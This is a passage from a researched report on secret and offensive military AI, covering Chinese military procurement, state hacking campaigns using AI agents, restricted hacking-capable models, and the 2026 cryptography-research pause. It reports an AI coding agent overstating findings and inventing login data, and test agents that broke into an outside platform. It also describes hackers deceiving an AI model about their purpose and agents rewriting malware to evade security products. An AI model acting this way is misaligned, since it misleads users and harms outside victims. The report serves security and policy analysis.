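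There is much less evidence about performance. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this or establish whether all the products in the documents had been built. Some Chinese military specialists also have doubts. Cheung and Lau cite experts who found that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They also cite evaluations that relied on small samples.

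The PLA's demand for DeepSeek, a model that anyone can download, also suggests that China's secret systems may not be ahead of its public ones, much as the NSA's attachment to Mythos suggests that it had nothing better. This fits the view of McFaul and Bresnick, who wrote that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories and not the Chinese government are developing the country's most capable models. But the public notices might look much the same if a military laboratory had a stronger model and shared it with only a few units.

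The Chinese defence ministry, DeepSeek and the state-owned arms maker Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions about military AI. Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of weapons. This commitment is hard to compare with the tenders, because a drone that tracks a target could still need a person's permission to fire. China's government also says it opposes an arms race in space, but Probasco and colleagues note that it has shown it can destroy satellites.

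The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The tenders don't establish that, because a contractor can download DeepSeek's models and build a military product without the company's help.

### Hackers who used Claude

Evidence that AI has been used offensively comes from detected attacks, because procurement notices indicate only what a military wants. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it described as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, to spy on organisations in several countries.

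According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of what the company called tactical work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts it found over the next ten days and notified affected organisations.

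Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside specialists were less impressed than Anthropic. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that experts, including some at Anthropic, said effective attacks of this kind still needed skilled people. Both views can be right. Anthropic estimated Claude's share from the speed, volume and pattern of its activity, but a campaign also depends on the few actions taken by the person who builds the attack system, picks a ministry to target and decides when to break in.

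More seriously, outsiders could not check the account. Toby Murray, a computer scientist, explained in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are digital traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same hackers have attacked them. US and allied agencies had released such details about other Chinese campaigns. In its report, Anthropic also blames the Chinese state without explaining how it reached that conclusion.

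Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and questioned the company's motives. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote, in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He was accusing Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta had released open models of its own, so LeCun's employer had an interest too. Anthropic had the records of what the accounts did, so its report is good evidence that somebody used Claude to attack these organisations, but weaker evidence about who the attackers were and how little help Claude needed.

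### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), made a better case for its attribution. It describes an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included government ministries, military bodies, embassies and drone makers. The hackers used AI at every stage, including AI agents that rewrote malware when security products detected it.

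Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group with ties to the Russian state. It said its findings matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described part of the campaign in July, and Anthropic named the malicious programs involved so that other defenders can look for them. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) still described the link to Russia as suspected. None of the hackers in the report had used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so a state can evidently run a serious espionage campaign with models well below the frontier.

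Anthropic's report also includes cases tied to China, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The information on Iran therefore comes from a company that examined its own customers. These ties don't prove that a government gave the orders, because the people in the report also include criminals and politically motivated individuals.

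In July 2026 hackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings of Dream, an Israeli security firm. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream called this the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government, although in 2025 Anthropic had counted government agencies among the victims of an earlier AI attack.

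Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had got into government systems, so the evidence doesn't come only from Dream, a firm that sells protection against such attacks. The ministry did not name a culprit. Suspicion fell on China, but Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said that groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks after handing part of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. Lee considers this the more important of the two stories. The timing is consistent with AI having caused the increase, but the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders.

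Knowledge of North Korea's use of AI also comes from a company, Google. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that in November Google's security researchers had described Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

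Not every large Chinese hacking operation is evidence of AI use. In August the US Justice Department seized the web domains of two platforms that a Chinese contractor had used to scan and reach targets, including NASA and the US Senate. The contractor's clients included the PLA and China's Ministry of State Security. Lee points out that human engineers had built the scanning system years before anyone could give the job to an AI agent. In October the NSA (2026) and the FBI accused another Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, of helping hackers linked to the government. The NSA's announcement mentions automated tools but not AI, and automated tools don't necessarily use AI.

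### Attackers whom no company can see

Anthropic could catch these hackers because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or can monitor. The company can search its records of users' requests for suspicious patterns, connect accounts that behave alike and ban them. It cannot do this for anyone else's model, and Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that it can see only how Claude is used.

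The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without sending requests to the developer, so the developer has no record of the use and no account to ban. A user can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Outsiders may still find traces in the victim's network, but those traces may not identify the model, as in the Taiwanese case.

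China's AI industry makes such models easy to obtain. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (War on the Rocks, 2026) put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. Most of those users have nothing to do with hacking, so the downloads don't help identify the few who do.

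Lee argues that attacks with Chinese AI are harder to trace partly because the companies behind it don't report criminal use of their products. Open weights are a separate problem. DeepSeek could in principle see a hacker using its model through the company's website and choose not to report it, but it can't see what a hacker does with the model on a private machine.

Careful attackers have an obvious reason to run AI models on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's summary, warns that sophisticated groups may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless hackers and those who thought Claude's abilities were worth the risk. They can't show what share of state hacking uses AI, or whether the best hackers have something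 better than Claude.

Politics also affects which state hackers American companies report. Anthropic bans Chinese and Russian spies when it finds them, but according to the Financial Times' sources it sent engineers to help the NSA. An American company is unlikely to publish a report on a friendly intelligence service that uses its model with permission. A list of the state hackers whom American companies have caught will therefore contain mostly America's opponents, regardless of which states hack the most.

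### Israel and Britain

Public knowledge of Israel's best-known military AI systems comes from research and journalism about systems in use, whereas the Chinese notices describe systems that somebody wanted. Probasco and colleagues name Lavender and Gospel alongside Maven as examples of AI that supports military decisions. On AI in targeting, they cite a 2024 Washington Post article about an Israeli "AI factory" for the war in Gaza. Such journalism can reveal how soldiers use a system, but readers usually depend on what insiders choose to tell.

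The British government has acknowledged since 2020 that it has a National Cyber Force, in which military and intelligence staff work together to carry out operations against opponents' networks. This acknowledgement does not establish how much of the work Britain gives to AI.

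## What offensive or attack-capable AI do companies keep behind closed doors?

Anthropic discovered the Chinese and Russian hacking campaigns by examining how customers used its models. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic or its rivals in the same way, so they usually learn what an unreleased model can do from the company that made it or from an insider who talks to a journalist.

AI companies come to have attack-capable software in different ways. Some train a general-purpose model and find that it is good at hacking. Some deliberately attack software and codes to get faults fixed or to measure what a model can do. Others build attack tools and sell them to governments. Only the sellers are doing hostile AI development as defined earlier, because only they set out to make something for use against an opponent.

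### General models that can attack

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos specifically to hack, and that the model's skill came from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without help. The company launched the first version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and showed that it could find and exploit software flaws on its own, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published three months later.

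An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw. To write one, a model reads a program, looks for places where it might fail, runs it with unusual inputs and revises its approach until the program does something its owner never intended. Defenders need to take most of the same steps. They often want a working exploit too, because it proves the flaw is serious enough to fix at once.

Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic offered them and others up to $100 million in credits to run the model.

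A restricted release is much less secret than a classified programme. The public knew that Mythos existed, and the partners could check Anthropic's claims against their own code. But everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At first, only trusted testers would get access to its most powerful hacking abilities. This makes Astra harder to judge from outside than a model withheld completely, because anyone who tests the public version may conclude that Astra is less capable of hacking than it is.

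OpenAI sets that threshold itself, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can take a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking as a sign that the model is good, which is a reason to want outside tests. Such warnings also have a drawback for the companies, because they attract regulators.

### Attack research for defence and testing

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to attack two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety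 margin the full cipher has. Anthropic said neither result affected any system in use.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is in the middle of replacing its older algorithms. It is much easier to discard a weak replacement now than after banks and governments have adopted it. Green's exception was the possibility that AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on, which would leave nothing safe to move to.

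Testing can also do damage by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was measuring what the agents could do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the hack as inadvertent and reported that OpenAI admitted in late August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it.

The public knows about the incident because it was disclosed, and it would have been hard to keep secret because Hugging Face, an outside victim, had its own records. When a test goes wrong entirely inside a company's own network, there is no outside victim with records of it.

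### Companies that sell attacks

Forbes reported in November 2025 that Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia, had won a contract worth up to $12.6 million from US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's hacking operations. Twenty also had a $240,000 research contract from the Navy. It marketed automated operations against hundreds of targets at once and advertised jobs building AI tools for offensive work.

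The job advertisements are good evidence of purpose, because a company that wants to hire hackers has to describe the job. The contract's "up to" figure is a maximum, so Cyber Command may pay less. Companies sent the Army 65 white papers for ECHOTRIBBLE, which suggests that Twenty has many competitors.

An older industry sells exploits and spyware (software that secretly copies messages and other data from a phone). In May 2025 a California jury ordered NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for hacking around 1,400 of its users in 2019. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former head of Trenchant, the hacking-tools business of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The US Justice Department said he had sold at least eight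 exploit components to a Russian broker.

Neither case shows that the products used AI. They are relevant because AI that writes exploits would be valuable to the same sellers, and because both became public through the courts. WhatsApp had the money and technical records to sue, but most spyware victims have neither, so court cases probably reveal only a small part of the trade. The Williams case also shows that a tool a company builds for one government can end up with that government's adversary.

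### Why the line is thin

A fair objection to classifying by purpose is that it relies on companies to describe their own purposes honestly. Pistono and Yampolskiy's worry about closed development applies here, because outsiders who cannot see the work cannot check the description. The sellers also describe their purposes in respectable terms, as when NSO says it sells to governments so that they can catch criminals and terrorists.

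Exploits are dual-use too. An exploit that a researcher writes to get a flaw fixed works just as well for a spy until the owner of the affected system installs the fix, which can take months. During that time, someone who steals the exploit or receives it legitimately from the researcher can use it.

A system's purpose can also change after it is built. Anthropic built Mythos as a general model and restricted it to protect defenders, yet the NSA was soon exploring its use for attack, which didn't require Anthropic to redesign it as a weapon. The distinction therefore helps in judging why somebody built a system, but it is little help in predicting what others will do with it. To predict that, outsiders need to know who has access and on what terms.

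### The cryptography episode

The best evidence of how long AI companies can keep an important finding quiet comes from cryptography. Public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography let computers that have never communicated before exchange secrets. These methods are secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve them, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. No such computer exists yet, and organisations have been switching to the new standards slowly.

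The Trump administration and the leading AI companies began private talks in summer 2026, according to VandeHei's Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to codebreaking. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

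**October and November.** The administration asked the companies to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November, according to anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using its AI on problems that could break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to reporting by The Information cited in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026).

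On 30 November, The Information revealed OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic published four papers about a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Rumours had already spread online that AI was about to break all encryption, and many readers confused the published papers with the companies' unpublished findings.

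On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. According to Hale's (2026) summary of the notice in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wanted operators to be able to switch algorithms quickly.

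The NSA described the danger differently in two official notices that day. In its own notice, it called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both can be true, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them years later. A weakness that nobody can yet exploit may therefore already endanger secrets that must be kept for years.

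On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The Financial Times reported the same day that the companies' unpublished findings, not Anthropic's four papers, had prompted the NSA's public alert. According to Faisal, the newspaper's sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects websites and online banking. Within a day of the alert, eight large technology companies had also publicly supported a faster switch.

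On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies had moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

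The companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The internal safeguards matter because the pauses concerned the companies' own researchers, who can use models that the public cannot.

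The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A US official told Axios that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). But nobody named the affected standards. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that nobody explained whether the discoveries broke a standard completely or only weakened some mathematical assumptions.

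On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and companies might have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in algorithms. The NSA might also require a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

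On 8 December, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), another Reuters story, published in The Straits Times, interpreted the statement as an apparent reply to the reports about the pause and the proposed rules.

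DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency's answer was less of a denial than it sounds, because the NSA could have asked for a halt in one field and still believe that it was not slowing technology as a whole.

The evidence for the request is strong, though it still comes mainly from anonymous sources. Three news organisations reported it, but they may have shared some sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to supporting their account on the record when he told a podcast that the government had correctly claimed the right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". The reports agree less about how the companies responded. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused, while VandeHei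 wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had.

### How long outsiders knew nothing

Nobody has published the exact date of the first private warning, so how long it stayed secret can only be estimated. If the companies first warned the government at the beginning of June, about six months passed before the NSA acknowledged their discoveries on 2 December. If they first did so at the very end of summer, the gap was about ten weeks. The specific weaknesses may have come up after the first talks, which were about the general speed of progress.

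One of Reuters' sources said on 6 December that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, which implies it began in the first half of October.

| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies privately warn the government | Summer | 2 December, from the NSA | Ten weeks to six months |
| Anthropic pauses | First half of October | 3 December, from The New York Times | Seven or eight weeks |
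| OpenAI pauses | Mid-November | 30 November, from The Information | About two weeks |
| Google pauses | November | 6 December, from Reuters | One to five weeks |

During this time, outsiders could already see from Anthropic's July results on HAWK and AES that a general model could advance codebreaking research. But they did not know about the unpublished findings or the talks with the government, or that researchers had been told to stop.

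People inside the companies and the government made the matter public. No outsider rediscovered the weaknesses or worked out from a company's behaviour that it had stopped a line of research. The first press report appeared two days before the NSA's alert, but the leak didn't necessarily cause the alert. VandeHei attributes the alert to the companies' warnings and says it came sooner than even they had expected. The NSA also had a practical reason to speak, because it needed many organisations to replace their cryptography and they were more likely to hurry if they knew that something had changed.

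Because the partial disclosure named no algorithm, people speculated that RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography had collapsed and that banks would be vulnerable within weeks. Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, fell below $52,000 and was at about $43,300 on 5 December before a brief recovery. More detail might have calmed investors but also shown hostile codebreakers where to look.

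### Whether a pause protects anyone

The main argument for a pause is that a stolen finding could help an adversary before defenders replace their systems. The risk is serious because the companies are largely responsible for their own security, and the NSA says foreign spies are targeting them. Even a few months' delay could help if organisations used the time to replace their systems.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly wrote that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months had already used up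 much of the lead.

Soghoian's objection is strong against a permanent restriction, which works only if every capable foreign laboratory fails or holds back. It is weaker against a short one, which only has to give defenders some time, though they can't use that time if nobody tells them to hurry. The research was paused at Anthropic from October to the end of November, while most defenders did not know they had a new reason to switch.

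Under the proposed rules, a clearance requirement could also force AI companies, which employ experts from many countries, to seek exemptions or restrict the research to Americans. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government had classified it. Reuters said a clearance requirement for AI codebreaking could be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

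A rule that gave the NSA a first look would make the purpose of the research harder to judge, because a weakness that a company reports so that people can fix it would also help the agency's codebreakers until their targets learned of it. Nobody has shown that the agency used the 2026 findings in this way, and its public alert helped foreign targets protect themselves too.

The episode supports a limited version of the claim that secret systems are ahead of what the public knows. At least two companies had unreleased models that found weaknesses the public did not know about. It doesn't show whether the companies were also ahead of the NSA. VandeHei reported that their progress "spooked" the agency, which might suggest that the findings were new to it, but an agency that had known about a weakness for years would also be alarmed to learn that commercial models could find it.

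### Government review of unreleased models

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Also in June, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

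The NSA has a central role in the testing. Its deputy director discussed the programme publicly in August but did not name the companies taking part, DiMolfetta reported. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities. The agency also has an interest in the results, because its hackers may want to use the models that worry its testers.

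On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the process to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei approved of the government's approach but didn't name the models or the sources. Some of these models may be the ones from June that the public already knew about, so the report doesn't establish how many other decisions remain secret.

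The order's 30-day period also leaves a gap because it covers only models that a company plans to release. A company can use a model internally for much longer than that, or never release it. Companies found the weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased models, and the government learned of them because the companies reported them. VandeHei's account suggests that the NSA now scrutinizes more than the order's wording covers, but the public has no rules to compare that scrutiny with.

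The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials could have good reasons to keep a test secret, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But that would not explain hiding which companies take part or how many models officials have turned down. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether a model is late because its developer is still working on it or because the NSA has objected.

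## Why is this work so hard to see from outside?

Outsiders usually follow a government's work through budgets, contracts, published inventories and requests for documents, but all of these omit some offensive AI work. The law forbids officials to disclose some of it and doesn't require them to disclose much of the rest. Few insiders know a whole project, and someone who obtains the software may not be able to tell what it is for.

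### What American law keeps back

*Executive Order 13526*, which the Obama administration issued in 2009, contains the main rules on classification. The Trump administration retained it, according to the Department of Justice. Section 1.4 lists eight kinds of information that officials may classify if they can describe how disclosure would damage national security. None of the eight mentions AI, but an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks could fit several of them, including weapons systems, intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems".

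Classification keeps designs, test results and targets from the public. It also covers work that companies do for the government, so contractors can't publish it either. Officials must set an end date, normally ten years away, though they can choose up to 25 years and in a few cases longer. If they classify a model's test results for ten years in December 2026, the public will see them in December 2036, when they will be mostly of historical interest. A leak doesn't automatically end the secrecy, which helps explain why officials often refuse to confirm what newspapers have already printed.

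A special access programme is a secret programme with tighter limits on who may know about it than its classification level requires. Section 4.3 of the order allows one when particular information faces an exceptional threat and the normal rules would not protect it. Even in the office that oversees classification across the government, access may be limited to the director.

Congress learns more than the public about special access programmes, but not always much more. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon can't start one until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. The defence secretary can withhold sensitive details from the full committees and give them only to each committee's chair and senior minority member, at most twelve people. The law also required annual reports on each programme's cost and progress, but a note in the Code lists that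 requirement as ending in December 2021. The public gets none of these notices or reports, so it can't tell how many of the programmes involve AI.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold records classified under an executive order if they are "in fact properly classified", according to the Department of Justice's *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act*. A judge can review a refusal afresh, but a 2009 Department of Justice guide says courts give appropriate deference to the government's national security expertise. An agency can also classify a record after someone requests it, if the agency has never officially released the record and a senior official takes part in the decision.

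People can only ask for records of a programme if they have some idea it exists. A public inventory helps with civilian AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies to list every AI use they were developing, buying, testing or running, or had retired, whoever built the system. FedScoop reported that the 2025 inventory contained about 3,600 uses. But the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national-security uses, according to Government Executive (2026).

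The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) attributes the department's exemption to the Advancing American AI Act and adds that the department remains "committed to transparency". The military keeps inventories of its AI, but they are secret, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. A Biden administration memorandum also requires national-security agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI, but does not require them to show the list to Congress or the public.

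The inventory exemption probably matters more to outsiders than it might seem. Journalists and legislators could learn which programmes to ask about from a list, even if it omitted everything about how the weapons work.

### What European rules leave out

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI exclude most military work from duties that might otherwise make information about it public, but neither requires that work to be secret.

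*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (paragraph 3). This exclusion applies to companies as well as governments, so a private arms maker does not have to meet the Act's requirements for such a system. The article also excludes systems and models built and used only for scientific research (paragraph 6), and research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions (paragraph 8). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the amended text contains all three exclusions.

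The EU AI Act excludes military AI only where the purpose is "exclusively" military. According to the Act's *Recital 24*, a company that offers one system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply, but an army's use of that system remains outside the Act, as does its use of a product sold only to civilians. A regulator could therefore examine a general-purpose model thoroughly and learn nothing about what an army does with it. The legal forum Verfassungsblog also points out that it is hard to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers.

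The convention of the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has three similar exclusions:

- Article 3(2) lets states leave out AI activities that protect their national security interests, provided that they respect international law and democratic processes.
- Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
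- Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely.

One of the duties that don't apply is in Article 8, which requires states to have rules on transparency and oversight. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". That phrase is slightly too strong for Article 3(2), which has conditions, but it describes Article 3(4) well. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), international law still applies to AI for national defence. The laws of war can make an attack illegal, but they don't generally require an army to publish how its software chose the target.

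### Few people know the whole

Section 4.1 of the American order requires anyone who sees classified information to have a clearance, a need to know and a signed non-disclosure agreement. The need-to-know rule limits what any one insider could reveal, and the agreement deters insiders from revealing it. Government employees and contractors face sanctions for unauthorised disclosure. Someone who thinks an agency has wrongly classified a document can challenge the decision internally and appeal to a panel of officials, but can't lawfully give the document to a newspaper.

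Contracting further divides knowledge of the work among companies. Toh and Ayoub report that the military got Anthropic's model through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Another company, Enabled Intelligence, won a contract worth up to $700 million to label data for an intelligence agency, including satellite and drone footage for training Maven. A person who marks trucks in that footage may never learn whether the software later counted traffic or helped choose a target, and the model's developer may know little about the footage.

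Outsiders can try to combine public information, as researchers did with the Chinese procurement notices. But Section 1.7 of the American classification order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something sensitive that the separate facts do not.

Classified networks also restrict access to the kind of usage records that let Anthropic catch foreign hackers. When soldiers use a model on one, agencies have to keep unauthorised people from seeing classified information, which would include any in the soldiers' requests and the model's answers.

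Sometimes even the buyer can't see much. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked its suppliers to fill in worksheets about the safety of their AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, a 2022 review by the unit found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon depended on suppliers "to self-monitor". Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls the combination of government secrecy and opaque software a "double black box".

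Some contracts also produce fewer records. Companies with other transaction agreements, the flexible deals mentioned earlier, don't have to give the government the certified cost and pricing data it usually requires. Pentagon spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. Much of that money had nothing to do with AI, but the Pentagon used these agreements for its 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google.

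### Budgets that do not name AI

The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) estimates that the Pentagon has allocated "at least some $75 billion" to AI-driven programmes since 2016. It says the true total could be far larger, because the figure leaves out secret programmes and those where the extent of AI use is unclear. Defence bodies with intelligence missions can classify part or all of their AI spending, so nobody can work out the true total from public documents.

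Unclear labels would make AI work hard to identify even if every programme were public. Missiles, maintenance systems and drones can all contain AI that has no separate budget line. Conversely, the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026, like DAWG's request, covers machines as well as AI.

The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the range of programmes that involve AI, but not on the money spent on AI. Toh and Ayoub based it on spending forecasts, and many of the sums they list are the maximum values of contracts. Five of the programmes they name add up to about $75 billion on their own:

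- up to $22 billion for Microsoft's augmented-reality headsets for soldiers
- up to $10 billion for Palantir's software
- about $9 billion for autonomous aircraft through 2029
- $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield
- up to $9 billion for cloud computing

By 2023 the headset programme had cost around $1.5 billion, far below its maximum, and it never produced an effective prototype. Congress has provided the money for Golden Dome, but much of it will presumably buy sensors and interceptors rather than AI. The estimate also omits secret programmes, and outsiders can't tell from public records whether these cost more or less than the amounts overstated.

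Other counts differ enormously. For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched for new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Pentagon AI contracts, including other transaction agreements | 2024 | About $600 million |
| Denford and colleagues | Money committed by all federal agencies | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion |
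| Denford and colleagues | Maximum value of the Pentagon's contracts | September 2023 to March 2026 | $90.7 billion |
| Brennan Center | Pentagon programmes that rely on AI, from forecasts and contract values | Since 2016 | At least some $75 billion |

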